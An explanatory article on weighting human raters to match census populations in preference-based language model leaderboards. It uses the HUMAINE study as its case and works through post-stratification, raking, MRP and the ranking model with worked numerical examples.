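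Prolific also tried to predict the winner of each comparison from the conversation, but was right at most about 66% of the time. The errors could reflect stable preferences that its methods missed, or raters who would vote differently if asked again. To find out, Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice. Until it does, nobody knows how much of the disagreement between HUMAINE's raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

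A more representative sample does not guarantee that raters will prefer the better answer. Prolific used an AI judge to score the answers for flattery and for how well they achieved the user's goal. Wins by the more effective answer outnumbered wins based on length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1. But after adjusting for model strength, a noticeably more flattering answer still won about 53% of otherwise even comparisons. If every group likes flattery to the same degree, reweighting the groups will not remove its influence.

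### Two countries and three axes

Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that HUMAINE covers only two countries and that culture could strongly affect preferences elsewhere. They attribute the restriction to their budget and the availability of census data for weighting. The budget is the more convincing reason, since neither country's census collects data on politics, one of the study's three axes.

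The researchers also name gender, education and socioeconomic status as characteristics that might reveal further disagreement. The study used only text, and its conversations were too short to show whether a model stays consistent over a long exchange. Because raters chose their own topics, the researchers did not control how difficult the tasks were.

Prolific said in its original account that it planned to add more countries and languages. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* now mentions participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, North Africa and "China expat communities", but gives no numbers or results for them. It still describes the core study as American and British. Prolific's *Leaderboards* lists a newer project on health advice, but no ranking for a third country.

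## Weighting the raters to match the census

Weighting counts some raters' votes more heavily than others, so that each group influences the result in proportion to its share of the target population. It corrects for deliberate overrepresentation of small groups, as in HUMAINE, and for the unplanned imbalance in other samples that arises because some groups sign up for online studies more readily than others.

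Survey statisticians have three standard ways to weight a sample to match a population: post-stratification, raking, and multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). They differ in the population figures they need and in how well they work for groups with few raters.

### Post-stratification

In post-stratification, the evaluator sorts the raters into groups after collecting their votes. The groups must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole target population. Every rater in a group gets the same weight:

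weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

A rater with a weight of 2 counts as two people. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare models A and B once. The population shares below are American Community Survey estimates for US adults, and the other figures are invented. A tie again counts as half a win.

| Age | Raters | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | A's win rate |
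|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 600 | 60% | 29.3% | 0.49 | 60% |
| 35–54 | 300 | 30% | 32.7% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 55 and over | 100 | 10% | 38.0% | 3.80 | 44% |

Without weights, A's win rate is 0.60 × 60 + 0.30 × 52 + 0.10 × 44 = 56.0%. Weighting replaces the sample shares with the population shares, which gives 0.293 × 60 + 0.327 × 52 + 0.380 × 44 = 51.3%. Most of A's unweighted lead came from the large share of young raters in the sample.

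The same steps work with several axes. The evaluator crosses the axes to form cells, such as Hispanic Democrats aged 18 to 34, and weights each cell. HUMAINE's American categories for age, ethnicity and politics would make 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells. Post-stratification needs a population count for each cell and enough raters in it to give a usable average.

### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting usually makes a result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. In the example, 38% of the weighted result comes from just 100 raters. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates it from the weights alone:

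effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 600 × 0.488² + 300 × 1.09² + 100 × 3.8², or about 1,943. Dividing 1,000² by 1,943 gives an effective sample size of about 514. The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The weighted result of 51.3% is therefore compatible with either model being better, whereas the unweighted 56.0% looked like a clear win for A.

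The older raters account for about three quarters of the squared weights, because each has a weight of 3.8. The best way to raise the effective sample size is to recruit more of them. Another 100 raters aged 55 and over would raise it from 514 to 819, whereas another 1,000 aged 18 to 34 would raise it only to 539.

Deliberately recruiting extra people from small groups also reduces the effective sample size for the overall result. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the example of a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another. A survey of 1,000 people in each region has an effective sample size of only 1,471 for the national result. Each region's result still has the precision of a sample of 1,000, since everyone within a region has the same weight.

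Kish's formula assumes that votes vary about equally within each group and that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Kalton and colleagues show that unequal variation rarely matters much for percentages between 20% and 80%, but that the formula can exaggerate the loss of precision when the weighting groups differ sharply on the outcome. In their extreme case, a survey weighted by sex is used to estimate the share of women in the population. The estimate has no sampling error, but the formula still gives a loss of precision. The exaggeration is much smaller in the age example, where a calculation that uses the three win rates gives an effective sample size of 521, close to Kish's 514.

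Weighting can make a result more accurate even while making it less precise. If the true population figure is 51.3%, the typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 4.9 points for the unweighted result and 2.2 points for the weighted one. With only 100 raters in the same proportions, the typical error would be about 7 points either way, because chance error would be large enough to cancel the benefit of weighting.

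### Trimming large weights

Evaluators can limit the loss of precision by capping the largest weights, known as trimming, or by merging a small group with a neighboring one. Both give scarce raters less influence than their share of the population warrants, so they bring back part of the bias that weighting was meant to remove. The table applies each method to the age example. After capping, the evaluator rescales the weights to add up to 1,000 again.

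| Treatment | Influence of raters 55 and over | A's win rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10% | 56.0% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 38% | 51.3% | 514 |
| Weights capped at 2.5 | 29% | 52.4% | 673 |
| 35–54 and 55+ merged | 18% | 52.9% | 718 |

Capping the weights at 2.5 raises the effective sample size by nearly a third but moves the result 1.1 points away from the fully weighted figure. The two effects almost cancel, so the typical error is 2.2 points with or without the cap. Capping works better when the people with very large weights vote much like everyone else, because reducing their influence then adds little bias.

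There is no single correct cap on weights. In a study of online polls, Pew Research Center trimmed intermediate weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles before a final round of weighting. That rule would change nothing in the age example, because a tenth of the raters share the largest weight. Evaluators should choose a rule before seeing which model wins, and report the results both with and without trimming.

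### Raking

Post-stratification on several axes needs a population count for every cell, and often nobody has one. The American Community Survey can estimate the number of Hispanic women aged 55 and over, but not how many of them are Republicans. Raking needs only the totals on each axis, such as the share of adults who are 55 and over and the share who are Republicans. These totals can come from different sources, so an evaluator can combine census figures for age with a reference survey for politics.

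In raking, the evaluator adjusts the weights to match the totals on one axis, then on the next. Each adjustment disturbs the match on the other axes, so the evaluator repeats the process until the weights match the totals on all of them. *Simultaneous Raking of Survey Weights at Multiple Levels* (2015) traces the method to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan, and Pew Research Center describes it as the most common way to weight opinion surveys.

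Suppose 54% of the population is under 50 and 34% has a degree. The table shows weighted numbers of raters for a sample of 1,000 over two rounds.

| Group | Start | Round 1: age | Round 1: education | Round 2: age | Round 2: education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 400 | 309 | 227 | 240 | 236 |
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 231 | 284 | 300 | 303 |
| 50 and over, degree | 100 | 153 | 113 | 106 | 104 |
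| 50 and over, no degree | 200 | 307 | 376 | 354 | 357 |
| **All under 50 (target 540)** | 700 | 540 | 511 | 540 | 539 |
| **All with a degree (target 340)** | 500 | 462 | 340 | 346 | 340 |

The sample starts with 700 people under 50, so the age step multiplies their weights by 540/700, or 0.77, and everyone else's by 460/300, or 1.53. The weighted number of graduates is then 462, so the education step multiplies graduates' weights by 340/462, or 0.74, and other people's by 660/538, or 1.23. This lowers the weighted number of people under 50 to 511, but a second round brings it within 1 of the 540 target. Each younger graduate ends up with a weight of 236/400, or 0.59, and each older person without a degree with a weight of 357/200, or 1.79.

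Raking usually converges within about ten rounds. It can converge slowly, or not at all, if a category has almost no raters or if the targets contradict one another. Kish's formula and trimming work the same way for raked weights.

Raking matches the total for each group but not the size of each cell. Suppose a full count would find 140 graduates aged 50 and over in every 1,000 adults, rather than the 104 in the table. The errors in the four cells cancel out and leave the overall result unchanged if age and education affect preferences independently, for example if graduates favor A by 5 points more than non-graduates at every age.

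The errors that raking leaves in group sizes don't cancel if education's effect on preferences differs by age. Suppose model A's win rate is 60% among younger graduates, 55% among younger non-graduates, 70% among older graduates and 45% among older non-graduates. Raking puts A's overall win rate at 54.2%, when the correct figure is 54.9%. An evaluator who has population counts for some combinations of characteristics can include them as extra targets. Pew Research Center did this for every pair of five characteristics: age, sex, ethnicity, education and region.

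### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Like post-stratification, MRP weights each cell by its share of the population, but it uses a statistical model to estimate the preferences in each cell. *Poststratification into Many Categories Using Hierarchical Logistic Regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) laid out the approach. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) tested it on polls from the 1988 and 1992 US elections by comparing its estimates with state results.

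The statistical model is meant to handle demographic cells with little data. Even if HUMAINE's 26 comparisons from Black supporters of Reform UK had all involved the same two language models, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. Adding more demographic axes leaves even less data in each cell. In a survey of 2,002 people, most cells were empty or nearly so, according to *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017).

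Post-stratification either takes a thin cell's average at face value or merges the cell with others. MRP uses partial pooling, which combines the cell's own average with information from other raters. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives a simple version that is equivalent to this:

cell estimate = (n × cell average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

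Here n is the number of raters in the cell, and k is the variance of votes within a cell divided by the variance between the cells' true averages. If the votes within a cell have a variance of 0.25, which is about right for a close contest, and cells typically differ from the overall average by 5 percentage points, then k is 0.25/0.05², or 100, and the overall average has the same weight as 100 raters. The table shows the estimate for a cell whose raters favor A 70% of the time, when the overall average is 52%.

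| Raters in the cell | Influence of the cell's own average | Estimate for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 61.0% |
| 400 | 80% | 66.4% |

Ten raters who strongly favor A barely move the estimate, because a group that small could easily produce such a result by chance, while four hundred raters largely determine it. The model estimates k from how much the cells differ, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it.

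In practice, evaluators usually pull each cell toward a prediction for that kind of person instead of toward the overall average. The model takes this form:

log-odds that A wins = baseline + age term + ethnicity term + politics term

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the computer converts them back to a percentage. HUMAINE's 36 American cells would need only ten group terms: three for age, four for ethnicity and three for politics. If the sample contained no Hispanic Republicans over 55, the model would still estimate their preferences from those of raters who are Hispanic, Republican or over 55.

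The evaluator then multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's population count, adds up the results and divides by the total population. To get a figure for women alone, the evaluator repeats the calculation using only the cells for women.

Partial pooling reduces the effect of chance but can introduce bias. The simple version, with k at 100, would give A 52.9% instead of 51.3% across the three age groups above. The group of 100 older raters moves furthest, from 44% to about 49%, because it is the smallest. A model that estimated k from these three groups would move them less, because their win rates are far apart.

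Including characteristics that predict people's choices also reduces this bias. Si re-examined a 2020 study in which MRP had done worse than other methods. The characteristics in the study's model had little connection with the outcome, so the model pulled the cells' estimates too close together.

### The Xbox election study

In the best-known test of MRP, *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) polled users of the Xbox games console during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

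The researchers crossed sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote to form 176,256 cells, with an average of fewer than two respondents each. One model estimated the chance that a person in each cell supported either main candidate, and another estimated the chance that such a supporter chose Obama. The researchers then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the main government survey didn't record party.

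On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, an unlikely group to study through Xbox, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

The study shows that MRP can correct a severe imbalance when the evaluator knows traits of the participants that predict their answers. Wang and colleagues knew each person's party, ideology and previous vote, which together predict the next vote very well. Evaluators of language models have nothing comparable, since age, education and ethnicity barely predicted how HUMAINE's raters judged answers. They also have no equivalent of an election result to check their estimates against.

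### Choosing a method

| Method | Population figures needed | How it handles thin cells | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | A count for every cell | Uses their averages as they are, or merges cells | One set of weights |
| Raking | A total for each group | Matches group totals, not cells | One set of weights |
| MRP | A count for every cell | Pulls their estimates toward a prediction | A separate estimate for each outcome |

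Post-stratification is enough when there are few cells and each has plenty of raters. It is also the easiest method to explain and check. Raking suits an evaluation with more demographic variables, especially if the population figures come from different sources. A single set of raked weights can be used for every question the raters answered, whereas MRP needs a model for each question.

MRP is most useful for estimating the preferences of small groups. Si compared the methods by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people with internet access from a simulated population of 50,000. Raking did nearly as well as MRP on the overall average but badly for people aged 65 and over, because the samples included few of them. But the comparison favored MRP, because its model included the same combinations of characteristics that generated the data, while raking used only separate totals for each characteristic.

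An evaluator who wants to use MRP but lacks counts for some cells may be able to estimate them. For its study of online polls, Pew Research Center took individual records from the American Community Survey and used a statistical model to fill in characteristics that the survey doesn't cover, such as party and religion. An evaluator can then count the people in any cell of this synthetic population. Those counts are estimates, and treating them as exact makes the final margin of error too small.

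The choice of weighting method often affects the overall result less than the choice of characteristics. Pew Research Center tested seven combinations of raking and more complex techniques on three online surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents. Pew's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that the complex techniques did little better than raking, and that adding political characteristics improved accuracy more. The original study did not include MRP. Gelman replied in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018) that complex methods help by allowing researchers to adjust for more characteristics. The two views are compatible, because an evaluator adjusting for three characteristics has little need for MRP, but one with eight may need it to use them all.

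### The assumption behind all three methods

All three methods assume that, within a cell, the people who took part have the same preferences as those who didn't. If 100 people over 55 represent every American over 55, they need to like the same answers as the rest.

A small difference can change the winner. In the age example, A won 44% of comparisons among older raters. If the figure among all older people were 40%, A's true overall win rate would be 0.293 × 60 + 0.327 × 52 + 0.380 × 40 = 49.8%, and B would be ahead. The weights would still match the census, and no one could detect the error from the votes.

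Dividing people into smaller cells can make the assumption more plausible. Older graduates who join an online panel probably resemble other older graduates more than they resemble older people in general. But smaller cells contain fewer raters, so Wang and colleagues combined very small cells with a model. A model still can't correct for differences that the recorded characteristics don't capture.

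Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They treated 1.5 million Californian census records as a population and repeatedly drew samples of about 74,000 people, skewed by income. They estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas, adjusting for age, race, sex and area but not income. The table shows their published errors, converted to percentage points.

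| Skew in the sample | Error before adjustment, whole population | Typical error per area, weighting | Typical error per area, MRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Typical of online panels | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Extreme | 19.0 | 18.3 | 17.5 |

The error of multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) was less than a point lower than that of weighting at every level of skew. Going from mild to extreme skew added about 14 points to the error of both methods. Under extreme skew, their stated margins of error almost never included the true value.

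Kish's effective sample size does not reflect this, because it depends only on the weights. Kawano and colleagues describe another version that also counts the bias from who takes part. For an unweighted sample of 3 million people from a population of 300 million, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 3 million. If the correlation between taking part and the outcome is 0.005, the version that includes bias gives about 400.

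## Applying census weights inside a ranking model

In the worked cases so far, everyone compared the same two models, so the evaluator could weight each group's win rate directly. This is impractical with many models. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, and a typical stratum made about 2,000 comparisons, or roughly five per pair. The study therefore included the demographic groups in its ranking model. It estimated how far each group's preferences depart from the average, then applied the census weights to those departures.

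Petrova and colleagues set out the equations in an appendix, and Prolific explains them in plainer terms in its original account of the project.

### Skills and adjustments

Each language model has a baseline skill, θ, and a small adjustment, u, for every demographic group. A positive adjustment means that the group likes the model more than average. Each rater belongs to a group on all three axes, so three adjustments apply:

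total adjustment = u(age) + u(ethnicity) + u(politics)

The advantage of model A over model B for that rater is then:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (A's total adjustment − B's total adjustment) / √3

This η goes into the usual formula for wins, ties and losses. Suppose A's baseline skill is 0.10 above B's, and the rater is an older Hispanic Democrat. If A's three adjustments add up to −0.07 and B's to +0.04, then η is 0.10 − 0.11/1.732, or about 0.036. With ν at 0.2, A's expected score from this rater is 0.517 points, compared with 0.545 from the baseline skills alone.

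Each of HUMAINE's five questions has its own skills, adjustments and ν. A rater with two labels on one axis, such as two ethnic groups, gets the average of the two adjustments. If a rater's politics are unknown, the politics adjustment is zero. Prolific describes adjustments for all 22 groups, so younger Americans and younger Britons appear to have separate ones. The equations have no other term for country.

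For each language model, the adjustments on an axis must average to zero, a rule known as centring. Without it, a model's age adjustments could all rise and its baseline skill fall by the same amount without changing any prediction. Centring also makes the baseline the model's skill in an imaginary population where every group on an axis is the same size.

### How large the adjustments are

A parameter called τ (tau), which Prolific compares to a volume control, sets the typical size of the adjustments on each axis. The computer draws raw adjustments from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centres them and multiplies them by τ. If the votes show consistent disagreement between age groups, τ for age rises. Otherwise it falls toward zero, and the age adjustments shrink with it.

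A Bayesian analysis requires stating how plausible different values of τ are before seeing the votes. The researchers used an exponential distribution with a rate of 12, which has a mean of about 0.083 and gives τ only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.25.

These effects are small. At the mean, an adjustment of one standard deviation adds 0.083/√3, or 0.048, to η. With no ties, that raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.4%. On the question about trust, ethics and safety, where about two thirds of answers were ties, the same adjustment would raise the expected score only from 0.500 to about 0.508.

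The sum of three independent adjustments, each with a standard deviation of τ, has a standard deviation of √3 × τ. Dividing by √3 brings this back to τ, so the three axes together have the same scale as one. A combined effect of one standard deviation then moves an even contest from 50% to 54.2%.

Small effects can still change ranks when models are close. Suppose five models have skills of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. If one group's adjustment adds 0.048 to the last model's skill and leaves the others unchanged, that model rises to 0.068 and moves from fifth place to third. Its chance of beating the leader rises only from 46.0% to 48.4%.

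The 52.4% describes what the researchers expected before they saw the votes. They report the resulting differences as rank shifts and don't give the fitted values of τ, so readers can't tell how large the adjustments were in win-rate terms. The prior probably had limited influence, because the adjustments of all 28 models help determine each τ.

### Adding the population shares

The census weights enter after the computer has estimated the skills and adjustments. On each axis, it averages a model's adjustments in proportion to the groups' population shares:

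population-adjusted skill = θ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

Suppose a model's age adjustments in the United States are +0.12 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle group and −0.12 for the oldest. The groups make up 29.3%, 32.7% and 38.0% of adults, so the weighted average is −0.010. Dividing this by √3 gives a drop of 0.006 in the model's skill, which lowers its chance of winning an otherwise even contest by 0.3 percentage points. The census weights have little effect here because the baseline assumes groups of equal size, and these three are nearly equal.

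Weighting by ethnicity can have a larger effect. HUMAINE recruited four ethnic groups in the UK, but one of them, White people, makes up more than four fifths of the population. Suppose that in a UK-only evaluation, a model's adjustment is +0.12 for White raters and −0.04 for each of the other groups. With a White share of 82%, the model's skill rises by 0.053, enough to raise its chance of winning an even contest to 52.6%.

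Like raking, the calculation needs only the total for each group. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the evaluator doesn't have to know how many people fall into each combination of groups, such as Hispanic Republicans over 55.

To allow for uncertainty, the computer produces many draws, each a complete set of skills and adjustments that is plausible given the votes and the prior. In every draw, it calculates each model's population-adjusted skill and adds up the model's expected points against the other 27 models. A model's published score is its average total across the draws, and its probability of being best is the share of draws in which it comes first.

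HUMAINE's 95.6% probability for Gemini 2.5 Pro measures how certain it is that the model ranks first, not the size of its lead. If only two models were in contention, a lead of 1.7 standard errors would give about the same probability. With enough votes, even a trivial lead would reach that level.

### Averaging skills and averaging votes

HUMAINE's method resembles multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), but it does the last two steps in the opposite order. MRP converts each cell's estimate to a percentage and then averages the percentages. HUMAINE averages the skills first and converts the result to win probabilities afterward. The two can name different winners, as in this invented case with no ties:

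| | Share of people | η | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Smaller group | 30% | +1.5 | 95.3% |
| Average the skills, then convert | 100% | +0.1 | 55.0% |
| Convert, then average the votes | 100% | – | 47.4% |

The results differ because win rates rise more slowly as η grows. Moving η from 0 to 0.5 raises a model's win rate by 23 percentage points, but moving it from 1 to 1.5 adds only 7. Averaging votes instead of skills therefore reduces the effect of the smaller group's strong lean toward A.

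Averaging votes estimates which model would probably win if a randomly chosen person compared the two, which is what most readers take a preference ranking to mean. Averaging skills estimates which model has the higher average value to people, provided that η measures how much each person cares, which it may not. A rater can choose A 95% of the time because A is far more useful, or because A is slightly better in a way that is easy to spot. Careless raters also choose less consistently, so their preferences look weaker than they are.

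When effects are as small as HUMAINE's prior makes likely, averaging skills and averaging votes give nearly the same result. If both values of η in the table were a tenth as large, averaging skills would give A 50.50% and averaging votes 50.48%. The gap is also negligible when everyone has nearly the same preferences. A large gap means that people disagree strongly, so the evaluator should also report each group's results separately.

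HUMAINE's ranking is also closer to an average of votes than its equations suggest, because it averages skills only across groups. Within each group, it fits one skill per model to the votes of people who may differ widely. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people with different preferences ranks the options by their share of wins. Individuals probably differ far more than demographic groups do, so most of the averaging happens within groups.

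Gölz and colleagues also show how far a ranking by votes can depart from average value. In their analysis, each person gets a value between 0 and 1 from every model, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the model they value more. Suppose 20% of people get a value of 1 from model A and 0 from each of its rivals, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each rival. If β is 5, A wins 50.1% of its comparisons, so the votes put it about level with its rivals, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

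If there are many rivals and each person votes once, no method can reliably pick out A in a case like this, however many people vote. The researchers built this worst case to find the limits of what can be learned from votes, and did not measure how often real leaderboards come near it. The result also assumes that one person's 0.1 is comparable to another's and that β is the same for everyone.

Asking each person the same question more than once can show whether a population is divided, which single votes can't. In the 70/30 example, A gets 47.4% of the votes, the same total as in a uniform population where every person chooses A 47.4% of the time. But if each person votes twice on the same pair, the two votes match about 50% of the time in the uniform population and 70% of the time in the divided one.

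Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between any two models. In one set of their simulations, a method that varies the number of repeats at random needed an average of 1 to 2.24 votes per person and task. However, they assume that repeated votes are independent, and someone who remembers their first vote may just repeat it.

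Neither Arena nor HUMAINE has collected this kind of data at scale. Aiyer and Shao calculate that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes could be on any models. HUMAINE gave returning raters new pairs.

### Weighting the votes first

An evaluator who wants to average votes can multiply each vote by the rater's census weight before fitting the ranking. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a related method for labels that people attach to text. The method calculates a post-stratification weight for each person and copies that person's labels the corresponding number of times.

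Copying votes to apply the weights is convenient because ordinary software can analyze the enlarged dataset. But if the software treats four copies of one person's vote as four independent votes, its margins of error will be too small. The evaluator should calculate the margins from the original raters.

Weighting the votes requires no assumption about how demographic effects combine, but it has no partial pooling, so its results for small groups are noisier than HUMAINE's.

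*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single skill score with a ranking whose top places represent people with different tastes. For a list of the top k models, its rule limits the share of users who would prefer any one excluded model to those on the list. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, so a longer list has to satisfy smaller minorities. The method needs roughly k comparisons from each user. If k is 10, that is many more than most of HUMAINE's raters made.

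The maximal lotteries rule chooses a mixture of models, such as A 60% of the time and B 40%, that no single model would beat on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that it gives the best guarantee available from one vote per person. With β at 5, the best model's average value is at most about 2.5 times that of the mixture. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE's votes to study disagreement by ethnicity and politics. It keeps only 15 models so that each group has enough connected comparisons. Even then, one ethnic group has 14,266 votes and another has 1,392. A buyer who has to choose one model also can't easily use a mixture.

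### Whether the demographic effects add up

In HUMAINE's equations, being over 55 changes a person's view of a model by the same amount whether that person is a Democrat or a Republican. The equations have no interaction term that would let the effect of age depend on party.

Petrova and colleagues looked for interactions between pairs of axes in the tie rates. They predicted the tie rate for each combination of groups by adding the two groups' effects to the overall average, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the interaction. For example, if the average were 10%, with older people 2 percentage points above it and Republicans 1 point below, the predicted rate for older Republicans would be 11%. An actual rate of 12% would mean an interaction of 1 point.

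| Country | Pair of axes | Variance due to interaction | Largest interaction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Age and politics | 7.0% | 0.9 |
| US | Age and ethnicity | 41.3% | 2.0 |
| US | Politics and ethnicity | 40.7% | 1.9 |
| UK | Age and politics | 35.2% | 3.6 |
| UK | Age and ethnicity | 28.9% | 2.3 |
| UK | Politics and ethnicity | 49.7% | 8.5 |

The researchers suggest that age and politics interact more in the UK because its party system is more fragmented. But these percentages describe variation between the combinations' tie rates, and much of that variation could be due to chance. A table with three age groups and three political groups contains eight independent differences, four of which are interactions. If the tie rates varied only by chance and the combinations were equal in size, interactions would account for half of the variance on average. For the other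 tables, they would account for 55% to 63%. All six of HUMAINE's percentages are below these averages.

The largest interactions are also small compared with the likely error. The smallest American combination has about 170 comparisons, so a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and no American interaction exceeds 2.0 points. In the UK, the largest interaction is 8.5 points, but one combination on that pair of axes has only 26 comparisons and a standard error of about 6 points.

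More importantly, the analysis tested how often people called ties, not which model they preferred. Older Democrats and older Republicans could call ties equally often but prefer opposite models, or call ties at different rates but agree on the winner. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the assumption that matters for the ranking. A direct test would add interactions to the ranking model and check whether it predicts the winners of new comparisons better.

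Petrova and colleagues give three reasons for leaving interactions out. The median combination of all three characteristics has only 105 comparisons, and 47% of combinations have fewer than 100. Adding more than 30 interactions between pairs of groups would make the results harder to interpret. The larger model would also need carefully chosen priors and more checking.

The sample size is a good reason to leave out three-way interactions. With 28 models and 105 comparisons from a three-way group, people in that group see each model only seven or eight times. The case for leaving out two-way interactions is weaker, because the median there is 400 to 650 comparisons. The researchers accept that this is theoretically enough for a hierarchical model. Partial pooling could shrink the interactions toward zero wherever the evidence was limited.

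They also argue that partial pooling already accounts for some of the interactions. That seems doubtful, because within a country the equations give everyone over 55 the same age adjustment for a given model, and pooling cannot make that adjustment differ by party.

Ignoring an interaction usually harms subgroup results more than the national ranking. Suppose younger Democrats and older Republicans favor A with an η of 0.2, while older Democrats and younger Republicans favor B by the same amount. In a sample with equal numbers of all four groups, the additive model finds no effect of age or politics and rates A and B as equal. If the two groups that favor A make up 54% of the population, the correct national skill difference is 0.016 and A's win rate is 50.8%, so the national error is less than a percentage point. But A wins 59.9% of the time among older Republicans, where the additive model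 still estimates 50%.

### Several votes from one rater

HUMAINE's published equations have no term for the individual rater, so the model doesn't account for similarity among one person's votes. Petrova and colleagues say it handles the statistical consequences of letting people take part for several groups, but it handles only some of them, by working out which group a preference belongs to.

If comparisons by the same person are correlated, the published intervals are too narrow, by an amount that depends on how unevenly people take part. In Prolific's June 2026 data, about 59% of raters made one comparison, 31% made two to four and 10% made at least five. Suppose these groups averaged one, three and ten comparisons. The mean is then about 2.5 per person, but the average comparison comes from someone who made 5.3. If comparisons by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the variance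 is 1 + 4.3 × 0.05, or about 1.22, times what it would be if they were independent. The intervals should then be 10% wider, compared with 4% if everyone had made 2.5 comparisons.

The effect on a single model's score is probably smaller. With 51 models, someone who makes ten comparisons sees each model 0.4 times on average. One person's votes affect the same score repeatedly only if a general taste, such as a preference for long answers, applies to many models.

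Prolific's findings suggest that people are more consistent in how they judge than in which answer they choose. Prolific sorted votes by how the answers to the four specific questions related to the overall winner. For example, some raters preferred one model on nearly everything, while others chose a winner they thought was worse in some respect. Raters repeated their earlier pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. But giving an AI judge a rater's past reasoning changed its accuracy at predicting the winner by only about a point.

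Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie, but HUMAINE uses one ν per question for everyone. This has little effect on which model wins overall. If one model leads another by an η of 0.3, the difference in tie rates between the youngest and oldest raters changes the leading model's expected score by less than half a percentage point.

An evaluator can account for repeat voting by giving each rater personal adjustments, with their own τ to keep them small. This works only if enough people vote more than once, because one vote isn't enough to distinguish a rater's taste from chance. The June HUMAINE data has 9,681 raters who voted more than once. A simpler method is to draw raters at random with replacement, keep all of each rater's votes, and refit the ranking. The spread of results over several hundred rounds gives intervals that account for repeat voting.

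Tracking individual raters can also show whether a change over time comes from new raters or from existing raters changing their minds. An older public release of Arena's data, covering April 2023 to August 2024, includes an anonymized code for each voter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes from this release on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among people who voted over at least a month, the same voter's share rose by 1.90 points a month, so new voters can't explain the whole increase. The codes come from network addresses, so several people may share one.

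The choice between models was steadier, with no trend in 2024 in the stronger model's share of votes with a winner. Chen and colleagues' results therefore support comparing models by which one wins, even across months, but not by how often people reject both answers.

Some ranking models include a term for each rater, but it measures reliability instead of taste. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates item quality and rater reliability together, so that unreliable raters distort the scores less. This suits tasks with a right answer, such as spotting which of two images is blurred, but for chatbot preferences it could undo the effect of census weights. If a small group consistently prefers a chatbot that most people dislike, the ranking model may classify its members as unreliable and give them less influence, even though the evaluator recruited them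 to hear a different view.

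## Checking for bias that census weights leave in place

Census weights leave a bias in the ranking if participants' preferences differ from those of other people in the same demographic group. An evaluator can work out how large that bias might be and look for outside evidence of it.

### Bias from a trait that the weights ignore

Suppose some people have a certain trait, such as having talked to an AI system, and others don't. Model A's win rate against model B is x among people with the trait and y among people without it. If a share p of the population has the trait, A's true win rate is:

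p × x + (1 − p) × y = y + p × (x − y)

Among the raters, the trait may have a different share, s, even after weighting. Putting s in place of p gives the win rate that the evaluator will report. The bias is the reported rate minus the true rate:

bias = (s − p) × (x − y)

The bias from a trait is its share in the sample minus its share in the population, multiplied by the preference gap between people with and without it. If either the difference in shares or the preference gap is zero, the trait causes no bias.

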